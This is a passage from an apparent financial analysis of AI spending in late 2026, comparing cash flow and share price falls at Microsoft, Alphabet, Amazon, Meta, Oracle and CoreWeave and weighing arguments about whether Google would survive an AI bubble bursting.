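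The gap between those two cash figures implies that Microsoft's capital expenditure was about $39 billion, or 43% of its revenue, compared with 40% at Alphabet. So Microsoft had money left over because its operations turned 63% of revenue into cash, compared with 33% at Alphabet, and not because it was more cautious about AI. Part of that difference may be temporary, since Alphabet would have reached 47% if its working capital had not absorbed cash.

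The table uses Baker's share price figures. The falls cover one week for the first four companies and most of a year for the last two, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

| Company | Fall in share price | Does a profitable older business pay the bills? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.5% in the week to 20 November | Yes: free cash flow of $18.6bn in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Alphabet | 10.3% in the same week | Not all of them: free cash flow of −$9.1bn in the same quarter |
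| Amazon | 7.4% in the same week | It has large shopping and cloud businesses, but planned capital expenditure of $220bn for 2026 |
| Meta | 12.6% in the same week | It has a large advertising business |
| Oracle | 48.1% in 2026, up to 20 November | No: its older business is too small for its data centre plans |
| CoreWeave | 44.8% in 2026, up to 20 November | No: it mainly rents out AI computing |

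The share price falls at Oracle and CoreWeave support Hassabis's argument. Both companies lost nearly half their value in under a year, and neither has a large separate business to fall back on. Baker makes this point about Oracle and writes that its bonds had "junk-level yields", meaning that lenders wanted as much interest from Oracle as they would from a company with a serious risk of default. Alphabet's credit rating was still among the highest of any company. This difference matters more for solvency than the share prices do.

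The pattern is less consistent among the four richer companies. At the end of October, Rapley (2026) argued in *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic* that investors were sorting AI companies by whether their spending was producing cash, and noted that Meta and Amazon had held up somewhat better than Alphabet. Three weeks later, Meta had a worse week than Alphabet, and Microsoft lost 7.5% despite its surplus, almost exactly as much as Amazon. An older business may keep a company solvent, but it did not protect any of the four from the selling.

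Microsoft's surplus may not last either, if S&P's forecast for the hyperscalers is right. But if Hassabis's argument holds for Google, it probably holds for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta too. Google would then survive a crash alongside three rich competitors, so his earlier talk of coming out "on top" is harder to defend than his claim that Google would be fine.

### Would cancelling data centres help?

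Baker, who thinks AI is a bubble and wants it to burst soon, had argued that hyperscalers such as Google might escape without being badly hurt, because cancelling their data centre plans would probably be good for them. A company that stops building keeps the cash that its older business brings in.

On 23 November he admitted that Google's 10.3% fall was "undermining my story". He may have conceded too much, because Alphabet had not cancelled its spending plans and investors were still worrying about new ones in December. Its shares may have fallen partly because investors expected the spending to continue, in which case a cut might please them. A better test of Baker's theory would be how the shares moved after a hyperscaler announced it was cancelling a large part of its programme.

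But the theory has other problems. Google's purchase commitments would make cancelling expensive, and investors were paying for the growth of Cloud, which needs data centres. If Google stopped building because customers had disappeared, it would save cash but lose much of the growth that supported its share price, so the option Baker described would protect Google's lenders better than its shareholders.

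### Advertising, funding and credit

In a real crash, advertisers might cut their budgets, investors would stop funding AI companies, and lenders would stop lending. There was little sign of any of this by early December.

Google's advertisers were still buying more clicks at higher prices in the third quarter, but that quarter ended before shares fell. Later evidence is indirect. Company profits were generally healthy in early December, and two big retailers, Ulta Beauty and Kroger, raised their profit forecasts, the Associated Press reported. Companies in that position have little reason to slash their advertising. But the economy looked weaker, with American employers cutting 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, and a recession would threaten Search more directly than a fall in Nvidia's shares.

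AI companies could still raise enormous sums. Anthropic completed its public offering on 20 November, at the end of Alphabet's second very bad week, and its shares fell below the offer price only briefly. OpenAI was still preparing for a possible listing in 2027. The start-ups that Hassabis had warned about are not listed, so the share prices of October and November do not directly show whether that bubble had burst.

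Credit was expensive but available. On 4 December the American government was paying 5.02% to borrow for ten years, less than at the October peak, though investors put the chance of another interest rate rise the following week at about 95%. Crux AI, Google's joint venture with Blackstone, was seeking a loan of up to $29 billion at the end of November. Lenders were worried about Oracle but had not abandoned AI. Alphabet was reportedly selling bonds in euros at the beginning of November, but that was before its shares had their second very bad week, so nobody yet knows what it would pay to borrow in a panic.
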